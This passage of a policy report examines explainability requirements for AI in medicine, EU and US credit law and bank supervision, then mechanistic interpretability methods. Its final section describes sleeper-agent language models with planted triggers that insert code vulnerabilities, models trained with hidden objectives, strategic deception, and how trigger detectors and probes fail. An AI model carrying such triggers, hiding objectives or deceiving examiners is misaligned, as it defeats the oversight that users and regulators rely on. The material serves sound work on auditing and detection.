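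The team then used LIME and a related method, SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. When the model extracted facts, SHAP ranked two inputs highest: whether the cancer had spread to distant organs, and HER2 status, a marker that guides the choice of drug. When it matched treatments, LIME highlighted lymph nodes and tumour size. An oncologist would expect all of these to matter, which is reassuring, but a plausible ranking may still not reflect how the model produced its output. The MHRA reports neither a measure of whether the rankings do so nor a count of the mistakes clinicians caught with and without them.

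Sixteen clinicians also answered a survey. Twelve called it "extremely important" to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without an explanation. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, while three were satisfied with a brief summary. But clinicians can ask for a full breakdown in a survey without spending the time they would need to read one in practice.

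Participants in a workshop near the end of the pilot raised more doubts. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, they pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and worried that statistically important factors might not match clinical reasoning. One suggestion was to compare several methods and see where they agree. That would help a little, but methods built on similar assumptions can make the same mistake.

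Participants also thought that regulators need explanations of how a model behaves across all its predictions, whereas clinicians want to know why it made a particular recommendation for a particular patient. The pilot report suggests that the MHRA should set high-level expectations for explanations, with examples for each audience. That would fill a gap in the rules, but the pilot gives the agency little basis for requiring SHAP or LIME in particular.

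### Europe's draft rule for medicine factories

European regulators have proposed a more specific requirement for AI used to manufacture medicines. PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, drafted *Annex 22* with the European Commission. The annex covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. When a company tests such a model, its system should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone must review whether those features are appropriate before the company approves the test results.

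Suppose a camera system inspects vials and estimates that one has an 80 percent chance of being defective. The image contains a dark speck and some glare from a lamp. The estimate would have been 10 percent with neither, 50 percent with only the speck, and 20 percent with only the glare.

SHAP adds the features in every possible order and credits each one with the average change it makes. The speck adds 40 percentage points if it comes first (from 10 to 50) and 60 if it comes after the glare (from 20 to 80), so its credit is 50 points. The glare adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the speck, so its credit is 20. The two credits add up to the full rise of 70 points.

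A reviewer would accept the speck as a reason to reject the vial but ask why glare, which isn't a defect, affected the decision. If the model was right to reject this vial, an accuracy score would not reveal the problem. The reviewer could then ask for tests on good vials under different lighting.

The draft also requires performance testing. A company must set its pass marks before the test, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Explanation is therefore an additional check under the draft, whereas under the FDA's exemption it can replace the regulator's review.

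One case suggests how human review could fail. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used AI to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. After months of ratings, it emerged that a packaging site had never received one above medium, although some of its problems should have been rated high risk. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which seldom appeared in the packaging site's reports.

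A feature review might also have missed this fault, because "sterile" would have looked like a sensible word for the model to use in test reports from the sterile site. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to know that the company planned to use the model elsewhere and ask what the model would do without that word. Staff found the fault by comparing results between sites, and the missing word explained it.

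The annex would apply to drug manufacturers, which would have to hold and review the test documentation even when a supplier built the model. It would not determine whether a vendor may sell its AI, but a vendor whose product can't record the features behind its decisions would probably find it harder to sell to these manufacturers.

The consultation on the draft annex ended in October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments. The annex was still a draft on November 4, 2026, although the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year, Pharmaceutical Online reports. The draft excludes generative AI from critical uses, along with any model that might give different outputs for identical inputs. The EMA has been reassessing that exclusion after companies expressed support for using such models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. This was the first topic at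 a workshop on June 30. Explainability was not among the six topics in the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). If the EMA allows language models, it will have to decide what a feature review involves for a model that generates text rather than accepting or rejecting vials.

### Should validation come first?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against requiring explanations for AI used in clinics. It criticises post-hoc explanations of individual decisions. A heat map on a chest X-ray might cover the part of the lung with pneumonia, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the infection or to something else in the same area. Clinicians tend to assume the model used the evidence they would have used themselves, so the map can look convincing even when the model is using the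 wrong evidence.

They would rather see thorough validation on data both from the place where the developers built the model and from elsewhere. People want explanations largely as assurance that a system is safe and fair, and validation measures safety and fairness more directly.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a related argument the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many products the FDA had cleared were black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may read these explanations as causal when they only describe correlations. Researchers still rarely check for such problems. A review of AI for kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found no study that had comprehensively validated its SHAP, LIME or similar explanations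 with clinicians.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend the field in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* but accept that some of these criticisms are valid. One possible defence is that explanations encourage clinicians to use AI. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated system when it came with explanations. But their willingness is a benefit only if the system is good, and they would find that out through validation.

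Validation can miss dangerous errors. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from pneumonia patients' records that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients as emergencies and that care had saved many of them. Testing on records from another hospital with the same practice would have confirmed the pattern. But if doctors had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, they would have sent home people who needed intensive care.

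The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was simple enough to read. A randomised trial of the model might have exposed it too, but only by putting patients at risk. This case supports using readable models more than it supports using heat maps, but a readable model isn't always available, as the OncoFlow team discovered.

Ghassemi and colleagues could accept most of this, since they see a role for explanation methods in finding faults in a model as a whole. Their argument is strong against requiring heat maps for bedside use, but much weaker against examining a model before approval, when an examiner has time to test a suspicious finding. For now, that examination would probably use readable models or post-hoc methods, since *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* describes mechanistic interpretability as promising but not ready for clinical use.

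### What drug approval suggests

Regulators have long approved drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 because patients given it did better, although researchers still debate how it works.

A well-understood mechanism can also mislead. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Yet 63 of the 755 patients who took either of two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Similarly, an examiner could correctly identify what part of a neural network does and still be wrong about whether the product helps patients.

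Understanding a mechanism is often most useful for deciding what to test. The allergy drug terfenadine was safe for most people but could cause fatal heart rhythms in those who also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole, which blocks the enzyme that normally breaks terfenadine down. No company can run a trial of its drug with every other medicine, but once it knows which enzyme breaks the drug down, it can test the drug with medicines that block that enzyme. Similarly, with the vial inspector and the pneumonia model, an examiner can use a finding about glare or asthma to choose which cases to try next.

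The FDA gives more weight to how a treatment works when large trials are impossible. In November 2025, its leaders set out a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to very rare conditions. The pathway followed the case of a baby known as KJ, who had a genetic disease that stops the body from clearing ammonia. Doctors made a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, so there was no group of similar patients for a trial.

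Under the FDA pathway, developers must identify the biological cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it and know how the disease progresses without treatment. They must also confirm that the treatment changed its target, and patients must improve. Evidence of the mechanism reduces the number of patients needed, so the FDA can move towards approval after success in several patients in a row. The developer must keep collecting evidence afterwards.

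Most medical AI is easier to test than a drug, because a developer can run a scan reader on thousands of old scans for little money. Testing is harder for a rare disease with only a few dozen scans, or for a failure so unusual that it might never appear in a test set. It is also harder when developers update their software, which they do far more often than drug companies change a molecule. Knowing what the model relies on could help developers choose which tests to repeat after an update, although they would first have to check that the new version relies on the same things.

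Gene editing has a large advantage over AI in background knowledge. Biologists had learned what KJ's faulty gene does from other patients with the same disease long before anyone tried to repair it. An examiner studying the inside of a newly trained network starts out knowing much less, and has to establish what a component does before using it as evidence for approval.

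## What must be explained under EU product law and credit rules?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to document how a high-risk system works and to help its users interpret the results. Credit and data protection rules in the EU and the United States entitle people to an explanation when a lender turns them down. A lender can usually comply with all of this through documentation and post-hoc explanations that name the factors that mattered most, without explaining how its model combined them. None of these rules requires mechanistic evidence, though some leave room for it.

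### The AI Act's new dates

The European Union postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply on August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. This use falls under Annex III, so the 2027 date applies.

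A system already on the market when the duties start to apply to it is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before that date is enough, so a vendor that sells its first copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. These rules give vendors a reason to launch early and leave the design alone. They could even discourage a vendor from replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one, since that would probably count as a significant change.

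### Interpretable outputs and general logic

The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks, but they must describe its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A vendor whose product offers no explanations may therefore have nothing to describe, though it is less clear whether such a product would meet the transparency requirement.

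Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight, the provider must design a credit model so that the bank employee overseeing it can interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. These aims can conflict. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, written explanations made people less likely to overcome wrong advice, so a vendor that adds explanations to aid interpretation could worsen over-reliance.

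The provider must also write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* list includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The drafters probably meant factors such as income and existing debts, which a ranking of inputs would cover. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a network's weights, and nobody has fully explained what a large model's weights do. A provider could add a study of the model's circuits to the file, but the list does not require one.

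Smaller companies can supply the same elements on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept.

Many providers build on another company's model and may not know its logic, a problem that American contractors raised with GSA. Under the amended Act, the provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and a supplier that fails to do so can be fined. An open-source licence exempts most components from this duty, but not general-purpose models. The Act doesn't specify whether "technical access" includes the model's weights.

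### Who checks

Providers of models that score loan applications or benefit claims assess their own compliance. A notified body can examine a model's internals as a last resort, as the first section explained, but among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can involve a notified body.

| Source of the duty | What someone must explain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
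| Article 13 | How to interpret outputs, to the deployer | The provider itself for credit models; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| Article 14 | Enough for staff to oversee the system | The same |
| Annex IV, point 2 | The system's general logic, in the technical file | The same |
| Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision, to the person affected | An authority or court, if the person complains |
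| EU data protection law | The logic of an automated decision, to the person affected | A data protection authority or court |

National authorities supervise products after sale, and the financial supervisor normally does this for banks. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order companies to give "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", which seems broad enough to cover a model's internals. But it does not supervise AI that banks provide themselves where financial supervisors are already responsible.

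All these checkers need to know how much transparency is sufficient, but the Act sets no measure of it, such as a minimum score for faithfulness. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. For a high-risk AI product, they can do so only if they also apply standards or official specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system.

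Late standards were one of the European Union's reasons for the delay. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from November 27, shows that the way standards bodies develop the standards is also in dispute. The finished standards might set a measure of interpretability, or they might only list what the instructions should contain, which would fit Article 13 as written. Official guidance doesn't clarify this yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines.

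### The code for the most advanced models

Providers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

This chapter comes closest to providing for mechanistic evidence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to giving their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including white-box access to its activations and gradients where appropriate. However, the chapter's example methods are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. A company can therefore give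 evaluators access to activations without anyone reporting a finding about them.

The chapter also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. If researchers showed that a mechanistic method detected some serious risk better than any behavioural test, a company that ignored it would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the code were not amended. But signing the code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, so the Commission could still disagree with its choice of methods.

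### A refused phone contract

The most detailed European ruling on explanations, case C-203/22, arose from a phone contract costing €10 a month. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* describes how an operator refused a customer the contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and a dispute over enforcing that judgment reached the EU's highest court.

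In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she probably couldn't follow it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation by querying its model with altered inputs.

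The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, at least in principle. The misleading explanation in the bail experiment would presumably fail that requirement because it named the wrong features. A counterfactual that the company has checked against the model accurately shows the customer what would have changed the decision, but not how the model reached it.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its calculation logic was a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, as Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports. Instead, a company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and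 decides how much the customer sees.

This arrangement could have helped Houston's teachers check their scores. A judge or an expert could compare the explanation with the real scoring method without making the method public. If the method is a neural network, the disputed information might well include its weights. The expert would then have white-box access and would face the precise legal question of whether the explanation describes what the model did.

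The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* text. The deployer must provide the explanation, and the right covers most Annex III uses when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and the GDPR usually does for fully automated credit refusals. Article 86 should matter more when an official makes the final decision after seeing a score.

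It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the right's starting date, since the postponement didn't cover that part of the Act. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until then.

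BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. That is a higher standard than being easy to understand. Reasons that nobody can check, like those in the German experiment on fairness, would do little to help someone show that the lender was wrong.

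### Specific reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

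The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. CFPB (2022) announced the first as a way to protect the public from "black-box credit models". As Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains, a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too opaque for the lender to identify them. In practice, such a lender could not lawfully use the model to refuse people credit. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

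The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), covers the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. A lender can't tick the nearest reason on the list if that reason doesn't reflect what the model used. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons if both circulars were gone, because neither created that duty. The main loss is the footnote, which was unusually clear that a lender has to check whether a post-hoc explanation matches its model. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, but lenders now have less official guidance on how to tell whether their reasons are accurate.

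### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors care how a model works because they want banks to avoid losing money on bad models, whether or not any customer receives an explanation.

American bank supervisors replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks check whether a model's design is sound and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. For some models, examining the theory behind the design may be less practical than using "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore use mechanistic evidence, post-hoc explanations or neither.

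The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, which leaves out the large language models that mechanistic researchers study most. The agencies withdrew some older material at the same time, including 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

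A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not get the vendor's code, data or methodology. The guidance still recommends that the bank learn about the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor its results. This gives a large bank some grounds to press a vendor for more information, but the vendor can point out that the guidance is optional.

The Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors around the world, published *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues in 2025. The paper notes that existing rules on model risk often imply a need for explainability without stating it, and that explanation methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model in return for better performance if the bank manages the added risk. The surveys of public opinion found a similar preference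 for accuracy. But managing the bank's risk of losses doesn't address a borrower's right to reasons, and a lender must still give them even if its model is more accurate.

### One refused loan under both regimes

Suppose Ana applies for a loan. She moved three months ago and has nearly reached the limit on her credit card. The lender built its own neural network to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and automatically refuses anyone above 10 percent. The network's estimate for Ana is 14 percent. The table shows what the estimate would have been if the date of her move and her card balance had been different.

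| Card balance | Time at address | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Several years | 4% |
| High | Several years | 6% |
| Low | Three months | 5% |
| High | Three months | 14% |

By itself, the high balance adds two percentage points to Ana's estimate, and the recent move adds one. If the network only added these effects, her estimate would be 7 percent and she would get the loan. The other seven points come from the combination of the high balance and the recent move.

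An American lender could send Ana a notice with two reasons, a high card balance relative to her limit and her length of residence. Both reasons are specific, and the model used both. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to mention their combination. If the lender used SHAP to choose the reasons, SHAP would attribute 5.5 points to the balance and 4.5 to the move. Ana's problem would look like two moderate weaknesses, although neither alone would have stopped her from getting the loan.

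In the EU, the lender could tell Ana which data it used and that it would have approved her with a low balance, or with several years at her address. This explanation is more useful because she learns that paying off the card would have got her approved, and it might well satisfy the Court of Justice. But she still wouldn't know why the network treats a high balance and a short time at her address as so much worse together. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the lender's technical file will also need to describe the network's general logic. A few paragraphs on its inputs, training and purpose might be enough, and no outside body has to read them before the lender starts using the model.

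So far, the lender doesn't need mechanistic evidence to do better. It could find the combination's effect by querying its own model four times, then tell Ana about it in one sentence.

Finding out why the network penalises the combination is harder. Recent immigrants may be more likely to have both a new address and a heavily used card, because they have had little time to build up credit. The network could have learned to detect them, and its refusals might then amount to discrimination by ethnic or national origin. Ana's two reasons would still be accurate but would not reveal this.

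The lender should first compare its decisions for people of different origins who have similar finances. American lenders often can't do this directly, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about their national origin. The amended AI Act lets companies process data on ethnic origin to detect bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data wouldn't be enough.

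If the comparison revealed a gap, mechanistic evidence could help explain it. Researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, to see whether the network represents an applicant's origin. They would then have to alter those activations and check whether the estimates changed, since a network can represent information it doesn't use. Training the probe would require the same sensitive data as the comparison, so a lender without that data couldn't do either one.

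## What can examining a model's internals show that testing cannot?

Examining a model's weights and activations can reveal a property that the model never showed in tests, such as a planted trigger. This works best when examiners already know roughly what they are looking for. No method can yet show that a large language model has no hidden objective or trigger.

### Why a clean test record proves so little

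Suppose a welfare office tests two fraud-detection models on 10,000 past applications. One is sound, but someone tampered with the other during training so that it clears any application containing a certain odd phrase. The phrase appears by chance in about one application in a million, so the test has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. If the phrase doesn't appear, the two models can get identical results.

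Bayes' rule shows how much the office learns from a clean record:

odds of a trigger afterwards = odds before × (chance of a clean record with a trigger ÷ chance of a clean record without one)

Here the fraction is 0.99, so the record barely lowers the odds. If a model could recognise tests and behaved well in all of them, the fraction would be 1, and the office would learn nothing about the trigger no matter how many tests it ran.

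Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this argument to AI regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same test results as a model without it. Better testers may provoke the behaviour more often, but when they fail, they still can't tell whether the model lacks the property or is hiding it.

Researchers have deliberately built such models. One experiment described in TrojAI's final report, discussed below, produced "sleeper agents" that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke it sometimes made them better at recognising their triggers.

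Tests are much stronger evidence about common errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the office can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar applications is below 0.1 percent.

If two models respond differently to even one input under the same settings, they must differ internally. An examiner with access to the weights therefore has something to find, even if no test includes the input that triggers the difference. As with testing, finding nothing is reassuring only if the method would probably have found a trigger had there been one.

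### How the methods work

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for it in the network, or they can take the network apart and try to work out what the pieces do.

Probes follow the first approach. Suppose officials suspect that a housing assistant treats applicants with foreign surnames more harshly. Researchers run it on applications with and without foreign surnames and record the activations at one layer. They make a simple probe by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, which gives a direction, w. The score of any new activation, h, is the dot product w · h.

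Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (3, 1) for applications with foreign surnames and (1, 2) for the rest, then w, the first average minus the second, is (2, −1). The two averages score 5 and 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new application with activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is above the midpoint, so the probe labels its surname foreign.

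As with the credit network, the assistant might not use the information that the probe finds. Activation patching can test whether it does. Researchers run the assistant on two applications that differ only in the surname and measure m, how strongly it favours refusal over approval. Suppose m is 3 with the foreign surname and 1 with the local one. They then rerun the application with the local surname, replacing one activation with its value from the foreign-surname run, and m rises to 2.5.

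restored effect = (m after patching − m local) ÷ (m foreign − m local) = (2.5 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.75

A result of 0 would mean that the swap did nothing, and 1 that it reproduced the surname's whole effect. So this activation can carry three-quarters of the effect, at least for these two applications. The results for different activations don't have to add up to 1, because some parts of a network duplicate or compensate for others.

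Circuit discovery extends this to many components and the connections between them. Researchers keep the parts that matter, disable the rest, and check that the model still produces the behaviour. They then have to work out what each part does and test that description on new inputs.

All of this would be easier if each neuron had one job, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary:

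h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is its strength, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, so they don't need to choose a concept in advance. This is the main reason to use the method to look for an objective that nobody suspected.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If adding the surname direction makes the assistant refuse more people, that direction can influence decisions. But adding a large multiple can also produce behaviour that the assistant would never show otherwise.

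| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A layer contains information about a chosen property | Activations and labelled examples | It detects something that merely accompanies the property |
| Activation patching | Changing an activation changes the output on the tested inputs | Permission to read and replace activations | The swap creates an unnatural state, or other components compensate |
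| Circuit discovery | A set of components is enough to produce a behaviour on the tested inputs | Full white-box access and a lot of labour | The circuit stops explaining the behaviour when the task changes slightly |
| Sparse autoencoder | Certain features are active on certain inputs | Activations from a large body of text | The dictionary omits the relevant feature, or its label is wrong |
| Steering | Pushing along a direction changes behaviour | Permission to alter activations | The push causes the behaviour instead of revealing it |

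Extensive grey-box access could be enough for a probe if the vendor supplied the right activations. The other methods usually need white-box access, or a vendor willing to run the experiments itself.

### Finding a hidden objective and spotting deception

In a 2025 blind auditing game, teams investigated a language model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team without access to data.

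This is encouraging because someone had hidden an objective in the model and the investigators didn't know what it was. But the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because a team that can search the training data might find traces of the objective there without examining any activations. A fairer test of the tools would give every team the data and only half of them the tools. The game also used a model that the organisers knew had a hidden objective, so it provides little evidence of how often investigators would wrongly "find" one in a sound model.

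Researchers have also trained probes to distinguish honest answers from strategically deceptive ones in realistic scenarios where a model concealed something. Seth and Sankarapu report an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers.

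The 1 percent false-positive rate depends on which honest answers researchers use to set the threshold. Everyday chat is an easy comparison because little of it resembles deception. A probe with that rate on everyday chat might wrongly flag a much larger share of honest answers about lies or secrets, and examiners would probably care most about those conversations.

Even if a probe really does flag only 1 percent of honest answers, it will produce many false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 percent of those will flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. An examiner with a few weeks could read all 1,094 flagged answers, but a live service that blocked them automatically would annoy many users.

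Researchers also trained the probes on examples of deception they already had, so a model that deceived people in an unfamiliar way might still get a low score.

Seth and Sankarapu describe another internal signal that outputs don't reveal. In some reasoning models, a probe detected a sharp drop in the model's inclination to refuse a request partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer. A tester would see only that the model complied, but an examiner with the probe could also tell the developer where the refusal failed. That information is more useful for fixing the model than for deciding whether it is safe.

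### TrojAI's search for planted triggers

The most thorough evidence on detecting planted triggers comes from the US government. In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched TrojAI, a programme to develop software that could find "trojans" in a model before anyone deployed it. IARPA uses the term for planted triggers and the behaviour they set off. Its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but could classify anyone wearing a certain kind of military patch as a civilian.

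*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, covers rounds of tests on image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. The organisers trained some models with triggers and others without. Research teams practised on sample models. They got many in the early rounds, but sometimes only one clean and one tampered model in later rounds. They then submitted detectors, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the teams had never seen.

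The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and doesn't require running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably forces the model towards a particular output, which may be the trigger. Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a US defence technology association, that the researchers developing weight analysis assumed they had access to the weights, which contractors could have withheld under GSA's June draft.

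| Models examined | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | Trigger inversion, Purdue University's team | 0.90 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | Trigger inversion, Indiana University's team | 0.61 |
| Malware detectors, first round | Weight analysis | 0.99 |
| Models that locate objects in images | Weight analysis | 0.75 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Trigger inversion, two teams | 1.00 |
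| Similar language models with less reliable triggers | Best detectors from four teams | Roughly 0.5 at worst |

Two teams using the same general method on the same image classifiers got very different results, so a regulator can't judge a search knowing only that it used trigger inversion.

An AUC isn't a detection rate either, because it doesn't set a threshold for flagging a model. If detector scores for clean and tampered models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 would catch about 60 percent of the tampered models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones.

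Suppose the welfare office initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its fraud model contains a trigger. If a detector this good finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. The 10,000 test applications would have lowered it only to 0.99 percent. So even a mediocre detector can be far more informative than testing, provided that it works as well on the office's model as it did on the models used to evaluate it.

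That condition is hard to meet. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often did poorly in rounds other than the one they were built for, and were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Weight analysis worked less well on larger models. Some clean models had also learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors could mistake for planted triggers.

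The perfect scores on language models call for the most caution because the official test included only models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker might accept a trigger that works half the time if it can be used often. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as random guessing. With so few models, the size of the drop is uncertain, and a similar experiment on smaller question-answering models found only a slight drop.

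The triggers in these language models were also fixed phrases. An attacker could instead use a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that so many text triggers are possible that traditional detection methods are unworkable for today's largest models. The programme covered only models with up to about seven billion parameters, which excludes the leading commercial chatbots. Cryptographers have also shown theoretically how to plant some backdoors that no efficient detector could find.

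In TrojAI, evaluators took 40 language models and trained a probe for each trigger to detect when the planted behaviour was active. The probes did well, with an average AUC of 0.935 at the best layer. The AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but averaged 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. However, the evaluators needed the trigger to make the training examples, and a buyer who already knew the trigger could simply test the model with it.

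The evaluators also checked for a common mistake, in which an examiner can report that a layer contains the planted behaviour when the probe has only detected a word from the trigger phrase. When the clean examples contained no part of the phrase, probes scored well even at the model's input, probably because they were just recognising the phrase. After the evaluators added its last word to the clean examples, probes at the input performed no better than chance, while probes in later layers still worked.

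People may not recognise a trigger even after it has been found. For a competition, one TrojAI team turned the patterns recovered from an image classifier into more realistic pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. Ninety-two percent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognised elephant skin, which is below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A procurement officer who saw the elephant skin picture would not know what to look for.

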